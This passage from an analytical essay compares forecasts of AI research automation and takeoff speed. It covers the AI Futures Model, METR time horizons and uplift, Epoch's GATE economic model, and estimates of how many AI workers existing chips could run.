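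The company's total compute grows sixtyfold over the period, from the equivalent of 250,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 15 million, and its experimental compute grows more than 500-fold. In 2027 the company keeps improving its existing model and starts no large new pre-training run (the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text). The training run that ends in March 2027 uses $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, and two further rounds add $10^{28}$ each, which doubles the total. Over the same year, AI's boost to research progress rises from fourfold to 2,000-fold. In this scenario, AI labour and experiments produce nearly all of that acceleration.

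Dean calls this division of compute a best guess rather than an informed forecast. In the table, experiments take only about 6 per cent of the compute that doesn't go to customers or monitoring, whereas Josh You estimates that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its research and development compute on experiments in 2024. Dean counts attempts at a next-generation model as training, which may explain part of the difference. But if You's estimate is right, laboratories had already moved most of their research compute to experiments before 2025, and they can't raise that share ninefold as the company in the scenario does.

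### Why the forecast moved back

The AI Futures Model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. With Lifland's median settings, the older model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, or in September 2028 on a more cautious extrapolation. The new one predicted December 2031.

About two of the five years came from correcting how the model treated the help AI gives before it can do all the coding. The older model had accidentally left out diminishing returns, so doubling the research effort made software improve twice as fast forever. It had also overestimated how much AI systems partway to the milestone would help, partly because of a programming error. Slower growth in chips and staff, new estimates of AI's progress on coding tasks, and accounting for experimental compute each added another year. Most of the delay therefore came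 from correcting the model, with new evidence about AI playing a smaller part.

### How long a task must AI manage?

The developers originally used time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives AI systems programming and similar tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A system's 80 per cent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds four times out of five. The developers estimated how the horizon rises with effective compute and extended the trend until the horizon was long enough for an Automated Coder.

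Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about how long the tasks need to be. Kokotajlo's first median estimate was three years. Lifland's was about 125 years, which Kokotajlo considered far more than necessary. It isn't clear what a 125-year task would be, or how much help a manager would give along the way.

The shape of the trend matters even more. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect each doubling of the horizon to take less additional effective compute than the one before. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some finite level of capability. Suppose a system starts with a horizon of one hour, the first doubling takes four months, and effective compute grows steadily:

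| Horizon required | Doublings | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working year | 11 | 44 months | 27 months |
| 125 working years | 18 | 72 months | 34 months |

The forecaster's choice of requirement matters a great deal if the doubling time is constant, but hardly matters if it shrinks, because the horizon then becomes infinite after 40 months. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that switching from shrinking to constant doubling times moved his forecast for the Automated Coder back five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, even the constant version gave 2030.

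Horizons had grown faster since 2024, but Kokotajlo hesitated to treat this as evidence that each doubling was taking less time than the last. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and he thought a simpler explanation was that companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They couldn't keep raising that spending at the same rate once it made up most of training.

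### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa objected to this reliance on time horizons in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He reported that the setting for how quickly doublings shrink could by itself move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought the time horizon too poorly defined to settle such a setting, and proposed a model with 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33:

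$$\dot{S} = \left(\frac{H}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}, \qquad \frac{f}{1-f} \propto (C S)^{v}$$

Here $H$ is the number of human researchers, $C$ is compute, and $f$ is the fraction of AI research that AI can do. People do only the rest, so 99 per cent automation effectively multiplies their labour by 100.

The exponent $v$ describes how quickly better AI turns into more automation. With $v$ in the middle of Kwa's range, going from 50 to 99 per cent automation takes about 500,000 times as much effective compute. He assumes that software efficiency is rising fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that constant rate, the 500,000-fold increase would take about five years. In his simulations, where the rates vary, the median date for 99 per cent automation is 2032. In most of them, research output grows between 300-fold and 3,000-fold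 by 2035.

More of that growth comes from compute than from labour. With $\alpha$ at a typical value of 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output only about 2.5-fold, while the number of chips keeps multiplying. On these assumptions, AI labour isn't the main reason research speeds up, even when AI does nearly all the research.

Kwa deliberately made several cautious assumptions. In his model, AI never does quite all of the research, and abundant work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. He also leaves out superhuman taste, and says takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if taste turns out to be very valuable. His results are therefore useful for estimating when AI will automate research, but of little use for predicting what follows.

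One of the AI Futures Model's developers replied that Kwa's simulations gave an implausibly high probability of 99 per cent automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was less certain than his simulations implied. They also disagreed about what measure should replace time horizons. Kwa preferred uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the people who use it. He argued that if AI did at most a fifth of the work at the start of 2025 and well over a third a year later, automation was rising too steeply for a date as late as 2049. The developer answered that nobody knew those fractions well enough. They eventually agreed that uplift might be the better measure by the end of 2026.

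### Back to 2027

New models led Kokotajlo and Lifland to bring forward their forecasts for the Automated Coder, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now estimated that time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

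By August the developers largely agreed with Kwa about time horizons. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses" and gave the most weight to uplift among programmers. A simplified version of their new method subtracts one from uplift, so that no effect counts as zero, and assumes that the result keeps doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Subtracting one from each uplift figure gives 1 and 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for the Automated Coder is May 2028.

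His figure for current uplift was a compromise between a trial that found almost no effect and a much more favourable survey of Anthropic's staff. Starting from 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest possible value, delays the result by about two years if the doubling time stays the same. That is less than the two-decade range produced by one time-horizon setting, though the doubling time is itself uncertain. A reader of the update objected that AI could make programmers many times faster and still be useless without them, so a speed-up doesn't show that a company could dismiss its programmers.

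The AI Futures Project added a third method, which extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They acknowledged that they might have been biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift method before setting his own uplift estimates. Their forecasts moved only slightly earlier. They judged that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*.

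On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change to their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this they calculate that AI is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, five months earlier than *AI 2027* predicted. But METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall speed-up were between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, and at the low end AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold. The estimate also covers only one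 company. It is more direct evidence than a time horizon, but the forecast moved a long way because of one uncertain number, and the next estimate could move it back.

### How long takeoff lasts

Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates. With Lifland's settings at the time, it gave a 26 per cent chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43 per cent chance within three. The median simulation took five years. The model behind *AI 2027* was more extreme, with each doubling of research speed taking about 0.7 times as long as the last. Only 17 per cent of the new simulations accelerated that sharply, judged by research taste alone. Very slow takeoffs were also less common in the new model because it includes growth in the supply of chips.

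Lifland has since raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves by about a tenth, because of progress in measuring it. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from another group, P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. Choosing the direction of a whole research programme is harder to check, and the tests may be weak evidence of that ability.

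Both forecasters expected a faster takeoff than their equations produced. Lifland's median was about two years and Kokotajlo's about a year and a half. Lifland thought a laboratory with abundant AI labour would turn to research that needs fewer experiments. He also thought AI would speed up the design and manufacture of chips and the economy that pays for them, none of which is in the model. This was his main reason for raising his estimate of the chance of a takeoff within three years to 60 per cent. Halstead made a similar adjustment in August, and said that accounting for faster chip production would make takeoffs longer than five years quite unlikely.

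## Can AI working in the wider economy speed up AI itself?

It can if the money AI earns, or the extra output it brings to the whole economy, pays for more chips to train better models and run more copies. Lifland expected this loop to shorten takeoff, but his equations leave it out. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, is built around it. It takes from Davidson the idea that effective compute determines the share of tasks AI can do but, unlike his model, doesn't let AI do research directly. Chips and algorithms improve through spending on research, and better AI helps only by making the economy richer. The model therefore shows what the economic loop might do without the research loop.

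### How GATE divides the chips

GATE models the world economy as if a single planner ran it. The planner divides output between consumption and investment in chips, research on chips and algorithms, and ordinary capital such as machinery. The planner also divides effective compute between training and inference. The aim is to maximize the total value of consumption over all future time, with later consumption counting for less.

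Compute spent on training goes into the largest model, as if developers trained one model continuously. The planner can then stretch that model by giving it more inference compute per task:

$$C_{T+\iota} = C_T \, \iota^{1/m}$$

Here $C_T$ is the effective compute used in training, $\iota$ is the factor by which inference compute increases, and $m$ is between 1 and 2. If $m$ is 2, a model trained with $10^{30}$ FLOP and given 100 times the usual inference compute performs like one trained with $10^{31}$ FLOP. GATE limits this substitution of inference compute for training compute to a few orders of magnitude.

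The result determines what share of tasks AI can do. Up to a threshold, the share stays at its starting level. Above the threshold, every tenfold increase in $C_{T+\iota}$ adds the same number of tasks until AI can do them all. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase adds a quarter of the tasks that AI couldn't do at the start.

As in Davidson's model, AI also needs inference compute to do the work. The number of human-equivalent workers on task $i$, which Epoch calls digital workers, is

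$$N_i = \frac{C_{I,i}}{R_i}$$

where $C_{I,i}$ is the inference compute that the planner gives to the task and $R_i$ is how much one digital worker needs. Digital workers on harder tasks need more compute, and a model with too little training needs more still. If a task calls for ten times as much training as the model received, and $m$ is 2, each digital worker needs 100 times as much inference compute.

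The planner can therefore use more compute once, on a larger training run, or keep using more compute to run every worker. The larger run is the better choice when many copies will do the work. In the model, once AI can do every task with the least possible inference compute, further training has no value and all the compute goes to running workers. Real developers would probably keep training, since AI might do useful things that people can't.

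Chips also become more expensive when the planner buys them quickly, because suppliers have to expand their factories. If $x$ is annual purchases divided by the existing stock of chips, the equation for these adjustment costs implies that the average price rises by a factor of

$$\frac{(1+ax)^{\chi}-1}{\chi a x}$$

The constants $a$ and $\chi$ determine how much more each chip costs when the planner buys faster, and Epoch considers values of $\chi$ above 2. With illustrative values of $\chi = 3$ and $a$ equal to one year, buying chips at a yearly rate equal to the existing stock makes each chip 2.3 times as expensive, and buying at twice that rate makes each chip 4.3 times as expensive. The planner also loses about 30 per cent of the stock each year as chips fail or become obsolete.

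Better chip designs improve only the chips bought afterwards, whereas better algorithms get more out of all chips, including those already in use. Ben Golub, who reviewed the model favourably, singled out this difference as realistic. A new algorithm can provide more digital workers almost at once, but factories have to make new chips before a better design can do the same.

### Why a third of the tasks might be enough

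Economists often argue that the tasks AI can't do will hold back growth, because they become the scarce part of production. They call this a Baumol effect. GATE includes it by treating tasks as complements. The bottleneck gets stronger as the parameter $\rho$ falls further below zero, and the default value of $\rho$ is $-0.65$.

Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a fraction $f$ of tasks, and everyone who did those tasks moves to the others. GATE's production equation implies that the economy's total labour input rises by a factor of $(1-f)^{1/\rho-1}$. If people can't move, the factor is $(1-f)^{1/\rho}$.

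| Share of tasks automated | Labour input if people move | Labour input if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

These are upper limits for an economy that starts with no automation, but the 30 per cent row still allows a large gain. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, puts the elasticity of American output with respect to labour at about 0.6. At that value, 2.5 times as much labour raises output by about 70 per cent, even without new machinery. If this took three years, the economy would grow by about 20 per cent a year.

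Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report similar results from the full model. Growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. To pass 30 per cent a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth", AI must automate 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected the bottleneck to matter more.

But these growth rates depend on how quickly AI takes over the work. If the same 70 per cent gain took fifteen years, growth would be less than 4 per cent a year. GATE's planner can deploy digital workers as soon as it has a capable model and enough chips. Real firms must also reorganise, and regulators may insist on human lawyers or judges. GATE also assumes that software can replace people in physical jobs without robots.

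### Twenty-five trillion dollars

The planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24 per cent of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. They explain that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year and that AI would earn much of that after full automation, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years is worth an enormous investment.

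In Epoch AI's GATE model, most of the spending comes before AI produces much of value. The planner diverts resources from ordinary capital into chip factories and data centres because it expects a large return, according to a summary published with the model (*GATE*, 2025). At first, the rest of the economy therefore pays for the acceleration, rather than AI's own earnings.

If investors expect AI to replace a large part of the workforce, they can pay for chips long before customers do, so the supply of chips can grow faster than revenue. If they change their minds, that growth can slow while AI is still improving. A forecaster who uses the economic account therefore needs to predict what investors will believe as well as what AI will earn.

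GATE's planner is a poor guide to those beliefs. It knows in advance how much compute full automation will take and counts the benefits to everyone, whereas an AI company doesn't know the compute requirement and can charge for only some of the benefits. The company also has to raise money and survive until the profits arrive. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that most work on explosive growth leaves out the constraints of running an AI laboratory.

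Epoch tried three changes to make the model less extreme:

- One reduces the return that the planner sees on research spending, as if other companies captured most of the benefit. This barely changed investment in 2025, even when the researchers cut the apparent return tenfold.
- Another gives the planner a 50 per cent chance of finding that AI can never automate more than 30 per cent of tasks. Together with the lower return on research, this reduced initial investment from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output.
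- The last stops people from moving out of automated tasks. With all three changes, growth still reached 12 per cent a year when AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks, and became explosive around full automation.

Potlogea and Ho see this as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI. They also acknowledge that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. That explanation seems at least as likely. Epoch's summary describes 10 per cent of world output as about 50 times the level of investment in compute at the time, so the actual level was about 0.2 per cent. The planner's opening investment was more than a hundred times that. There is little reason to trust the model's dates when the first of its numbers that anyone can check is so far off.

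Potlogea and Ho call GATE's default prediction of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI says that the outputs are not its forecasts and warns that some settings produce numerical errors. GATE is more useful for showing that growth can be rapid before full automation, even if the tasks that still need humans are a bottleneck. That result depends on the model's assumption that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

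The model may also be too conservative in some respects. It leaves out improvements in technology other than AI, which would raise growth further. It also practically rules out a software intelligence explosion because, as Potlogea and Ho note, algorithms in the model could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000 per cent.

### Who will buy all this work?

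The loop also depends on demand for AI. In October 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI wrote that the chips that companies are installing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there would be work for those agents. If firms adopt AI slowly, chips sit idle or their output sells at low prices, and investors have to cover the difference.

Falling prices make it less certain that more AI labour will bring in more revenue. David Roodman and Lynette Bye, also writing for Epoch in 2026, estimate that the price of AI falls by a factor of 13 each year. At that rate, customers would have to buy 13 times as much of the same work each year to keep revenue level. Revenue may still grow quickly, because cheaper AI makes new uses worthwhile and companies can charge more for better models. But a large increase in AI labour can produce a much smaller increase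 in the money available for chips.

GATE is limited as a way to judge the economic loop because its planner values extra output directly and the model has no prices, wages or competing AI companies. In a competitive market, most of the benefit of cheap AI might go to customers. The economy would grow, but the companies that train frontier models would get little of the gain, and someone else would have to decide to invest it in chips.

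### Ordinary work or research?

Erdil and Barnett argue that AI will create most of its value, and most of the acceleration in growth, by doing ordinary jobs. They start with American output per worker, which grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that annual growth to private research and development. Including public research brings the total to about 0.4 points, only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment, and the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

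They add that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour, so a company that wants to make money from AI should automate ordinary work. The much larger economy that results can invest in more capital and improve its technology through experience, without relying mainly on formal research.

Their other argument is about which work AI will be able to do first. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judge that abstract reasoning would be enough for only six. Only one of the five most important tasks is among those six. The other four involve work such as preparing tissue samples, directing studies and handling toxic materials. They argue that by the time AI could do all of this, it could already do most other jobs.

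Much of this evidence is about the value of AI in general and is less informative about how fast AI will improve. AI research is a very small part of the economy, so automating it could add little to GDP directly and still make the next model arrive much sooner. Medical scientists are also an awkward comparison for AI researchers, who do most of their work on computers.

There are several reasons to expect AI companies to automate their own research early, and Davidson made a similar assumption. Their researchers are expensive, so even an AI that costs a lot to run may be worth using in their place. The companies can train AI on records of their own code and experiments. They don't have to persuade customers to change how they work, and few regulations require a person to do the job. Mistakes also do less harm in research than in surgery, since one good idea can make up for many failures.

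Erdil and Barnett's stronger argument is that AI researchers would soon need more experiments than a fixed stock of chips could run. AI could help produce more chips, but only if chip makers and their suppliers used it widely. On this view, a company might automate its research first and still have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

They also pointed out that better programming tools, including early AI assistants, had sped up research only slightly. That evidence is now weaker because they were writing when GPT-4.5 was available, well before the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic. METR's estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that AI can speed up research noticeably before it has transformed the wider economy.

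### Two loops together

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) argue that research and economic feedback loops can together produce explosive growth even when neither would alone.

Better research and higher earnings can sustain AI progress together even if progress would fade with either one alone. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each doubling of AI capability leads to 0.6 of a further doubling through better research and 0.5 through earnings that buy more chips. With research alone, one doubling leads to 0.6 of another, then 0.36, and so on, for a total approaching 2.5 doublings. With earnings alone, the total approaches two. With both, each doubling leads to 1.1 more, so each round of improvement is larger than the one before.

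Acceleration could therefore sustain itself even if neither the research loop nor AI companies' earnings were enough alone, so a forecaster has to consider them together.

Adding the loops together doesn't show how long each round takes. A laboratory can train a model with a better algorithm and start using it within months. Money from customers takes longer to have an effect, because chips, data centres and sometimes factories have to be built first. The same total feedback could therefore produce fast acceleration if most of it comes from research, or a takeoff that lasts many years if it depends on new factories.

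### Chips, power and heat

*GATE* cites an estimate that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production. If it takes four to five years, as the estimate mentioned earlier suggests, the loop would be slower still. The makers of the specialised equipment that factories need also have to expand. GATE represents these constraints by raising the price of faster purchases, so in the model enough money can always buy faster growth. In reality, there may be no factory able to supply the extra chips for a year or two, whatever the price.

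Electricity is a similar problem, because new data centres need power stations and grid connections, and more spending can't always speed these up. *GATE* doesn't model electricity supply separately, and says that doing so could substantially change when and how widely people use AI.

The model caps computation at $2 \times 10^{38}$ FLOP a year because of how much heat the Earth can safely absorb. The cap assumes the most efficient conventional chips possible and energy equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An Nvidia H100 can do about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP a year, so reaching the cap would take almost 7 million billion of them. Companies would run short of factories and power long before that.

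A single training run may face a much lower limit. The GATE paper cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), who found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs between $10^{28}$ and $10^{31}$ FLOP. Even at the top of that range, developers would need algorithms 100,000 times as efficient as those of 2020 to reach Davidson's median requirement for AGI. Separate copies of a finished model don't have to exchange data so quickly, so they can run in many data centres. Once training runs reach a certain size, developers may find it much easier to buy more AI workers than a larger run.

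These delays also limit how fast a takeoff the economic loop can produce. If AI went from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it in less than a year, the revenue earned in that time would arrive too late to pay for new data centres or chip factories. Such a takeoff would have to run on chips that companies had already installed or ordered.

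## How much work could the existing chips do?

A company that has just trained a large model has enough chips to run many copies of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a developer could reuse those chips to run "millions of instances" of the model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought clusters would be large enough for this by about 2027.

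The calculation behind such claims is short. Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of a word. For every token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition with each of its active parameters, the numbers set in training that it uses for that token. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about $2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token. Suppose a developer trained it with $10^{27}$ FLOP over 100 days, so that the chips did $10^{25}$ FLOP a day. If they could do as many when running the model, they would produce

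$$\frac{10^{25}\ \text{FLOP per day}}{2\times 10^{11}\ \text{FLOP per token}} = 5\times 10^{13}\ \text{tokens per day}$$

or 50 trillion tokens. If a person gets through 240,000 tokens of thought in a working day, that is the daily thinking of about 208 million people. It would also be enough for 7 million copies working day and night at ten times human speed, which is close to what Amodei described.

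The chips used for a larger training run can run more copies of the resulting model, even though each copy needs more compute. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text, training takes 100 times as much compute, but producing each token takes only ten times as much. If the training run takes equally long, its chips can run ten times as many copies. Davidson estimated that the chips that trained GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each writing ten words a second, and that two more scale-ups of this size would raise the number to 30 million.

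This affects takeoff speed because when a laboratory first trains a model that can do a certain job, it already has the chips to run huge numbers of copies. AI labour therefore doesn't have to build up slowly, as a human profession does.

### From 200 million workers to a few million

The figure of 208 million is much too high, partly because chips do less useful calculation when they generate text than when they train a model. In training, the whole text is available in advance, so the chips can process many tokens together. When generating text, a model has to finish each token before starting the next, and the chips must fetch the parameters from memory again for each one. Chips that serve many users at once can use each fetch for all of them, but they still spend much of their time waiting for data.

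If the chips reached 40 per cent of their top calculating speed in training and 10 per cent afterwards, output would fall to 12.5 trillion tokens a day, equivalent to 52 million workers. Dean assumes the 10 per cent figure for OpenAI's service to customers in 2024.

AI also needs more tokens than a person for many kinds of work. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a programming task from METR's tests that takes a skilled person an hour. Eight hours of such work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens. At that rate, 12.5 trillion tokens a day would do the work of between 1.6 million and 16 million people, with a middle value of about 5 million.

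### Counting OpenAI's workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had chips equivalent to 1.1 million Nvidia H100s and used 44 per cent of them to run models. If these ran at 5 to 30 per cent of their top speed, they did about $10^{25}$ FLOP a day. Epoch guessed that GPT-5 had 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters, which would allow roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

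Usage figures gave a similar result. ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day. Epoch assumed that each message was 4,000 tokens long and that other companies' software added another 25% to the token count, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

Epoch then needed to know how many tokens equal one person's working day. It tried both human thinking speed, which it put at 380 words a minute, and the METR tasks. It also mentioned an older method, which divides a company's compute by the amount of calculation a human brain does, often put at about $10^{15}$ FLOP a second. The three methods give very different answers:

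| Method | OpenAI's daily capacity | Daily needs of one worker | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation done by a brain | $10^{25}$ FLOP | $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP | about 116,000 |
| Human thinking speed | 19 trillion tokens | 240,000 tokens | about 80 million |
| Tokens used on software tasks | 19 trillion tokens | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |

Epoch used the two token methods to derive a median of 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is near the middle of the range for software tasks, so the thinking-speed method seems mainly to have raised the upper end of the interval. In May 2026, Epoch estimated OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If nothing else had changed, that would raise the median to about 11 million.

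Epoch rounds the brain-based figure to 100,000 and describes it as "around 500×" smaller than its own median estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is 70. Even 70 overstates the difference, because the brain calculation assumes 24 hours of work a day and the token calculations assume eight. If 116,000 artificial brains ran all day, they would do the work of about 350,000 people, which is a twentieth of Epoch's median.

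The figure of 7 million workers is the total labour the chips in the calculation could supply if they did nothing else. OpenAI couldn't have put that many extra workers on a project, because it was already using the chips to serve ChatGPT's users.

### How much work is in a token?

The brain comparison made sense when no AI could do much professional work and forecasters had nothing else to measure. It assumes that software needs as much computation as a brain to do the same job, but there is no particular reason why it should. A language model may need far less computation than a brain for translation and far more for a task that a child finds easy. It is also unknown how much computation a brain does. If the true figure were $10^{14}$ FLOP per second instead of $10^{15}$, the same chips could run ten times as many AI workers.

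Thinking speed is easier to measure, but the method treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token of human thought. Epoch notes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need. On the METR tasks, however, it uses 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would.

Counting the tokens used on real tasks is the best of these methods because it starts from finished work. But the tasks all involve software, and the count assumes that the AI succeeds. If half the attempts fail, each finished task takes twice as many tokens and the estimated number of workers halves, even before counting the time someone spends finding the failures.

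Another reason for caution is that large companies may waste many of the tokens they use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Most of those would have been tokens the models read, but Epoch estimates that the models wrote about 1 million tokens per employee per day. At 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day per human-equivalent worker, Meta had up to one AI worker per employee. Unless Meta was getting nearly twice as much done, many of those tokens must have gone on failed attempts, repeated drafts or work that nobody needed.

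Total token counts are even less reliable, because an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, rereads its earlier instructions and results at every step. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, more than 85 per cent of the tokens agents use are text from earlier steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. If only 15 per cent of the tokens are new, dividing the total by a worker's daily tokens overstates the number of workers almost sevenfold.

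### Memory and speed

Rereading needs little calculation because the chips keep a processed record of the earlier text, known as the KV cache. But each copy needs its own record, which takes up more memory as the copy works. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) explains that agents can run out of memory while the chips are using little of their calculating speed and memory bandwidth (the rate at which they can fetch data). A count of workers based only on FLOP omits this limit.

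A given set of chips can do much less work when each request contains more text. Epoch AI estimated how fast Nvidia's most advanced chips, the GB200 and GB300, could run Kimi K2.6, a large model whose design is public. It counted all the chips of these types that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, and adjusted its calculations to match 111 test runs, in which chips achieved about 65 per cent of their rated calculating speed and 30 per cent of their rated bandwidth. With 8,000 tokens of text in each request, the chips could together generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens, which is closer to how some agents work, they could generate only 500 million. A forecaster who assumed short requests could therefore overestimate the number of AI workers by a factor of 40.

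A company must also choose between many slow copies and a few fast ones. Dean gives an example with a model of 10 trillion parameters and 1,000 very large chips of a kind he expected in 2027. If each chip holds all the parameters and serves as many users as its memory allows, the company gets 440,000 parallel copies, each writing 45 tokens a second. If the company instead splits the parameters across groups of ten chips, with each group serving only ten users, it gets 1,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. Multiplying the largest number of copies by the highest speed therefore overstates how much work the chips could do.

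Dean used this trade-off to forecast how many AI researchers the leading company in *AI 2027* would have. By the end of 2027, the company runs about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 per cent of its compute. His detailed table gives a somewhat lower forecast of 600,000 copies, each writing 430 tokens a second. Together they would write about 22 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than Epoch estimated for all of OpenAI in 2025. That is equivalent to 93 million people by thinking speed, or between 3 million and 28 million if doing one person's work takes as many tokens as GPT-5 uses on software tasks.

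Much of this labour depends on technology that Dean predicted. He assumed that AI would help design special chips for running models, and that researchers would shrink the best model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion within a year while making it far more capable. Without the smaller model, the same chips would run fewer or slower copies.

Chips' capacity to run agents has grown faster than their calculating speed. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. If the capacity of OpenAI's chips had grown at the same rates, 7 million workers would have become 32 million on the first measure and 18 million on the second. However, the 4.6-fold figure comes from a model of how chips perform. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность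 ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that in a check with the AI model Kimi K3, a GB300 processed only about half as much as predicted. The growth rate could still be right if older chips also fall short by half.

### The agents of 2027

Jason Li also estimated how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers will ship through 2027. The summary of his October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 million to 171 million agents running at once, if they all use frontier models. Each agent in this count is one continuously running session of a model.

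High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Li's estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) therefore starts with projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027. He worked out how many GB300 chips that memory would be enough for and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. Many of these chips don't exist yet, and companies may take longer than expected to build data centres for them.

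Li and Bye then convert agents into workers by counting hours. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so each agent counts as 4.2 employees, for a total of 140 million to 700 million. They compare this with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The conversion does not adjust for how fast an agent works or how good the results are. An hour in which an agent makes no progress counts the same as an hour in which it writes a program that would take a person a week.

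The estimate depends more on the choice of model than on any uncertainty about the chips. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. Those agents would be useful only for jobs the model can do, although the price of a given level of ability is falling quickly.

These figures cover the whole world's supply of chips, so they aren't comparable with Epoch's 7 million for OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their share stayed the same, they could run between 7 million and 51 million of Li's agents, with no compute left for training or experiments.

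### Seven million is few and many

More than 3 billion people work, so 7 million additional workers would increase the world's workforce by about 0.2 per cent. Even if they could do every job, they wouldn't cause explosive economic growth. A takeoff that depends on AI doing ordinary work needs hundreds of times as much labour, and so many more chips or models that take much less compute to run.

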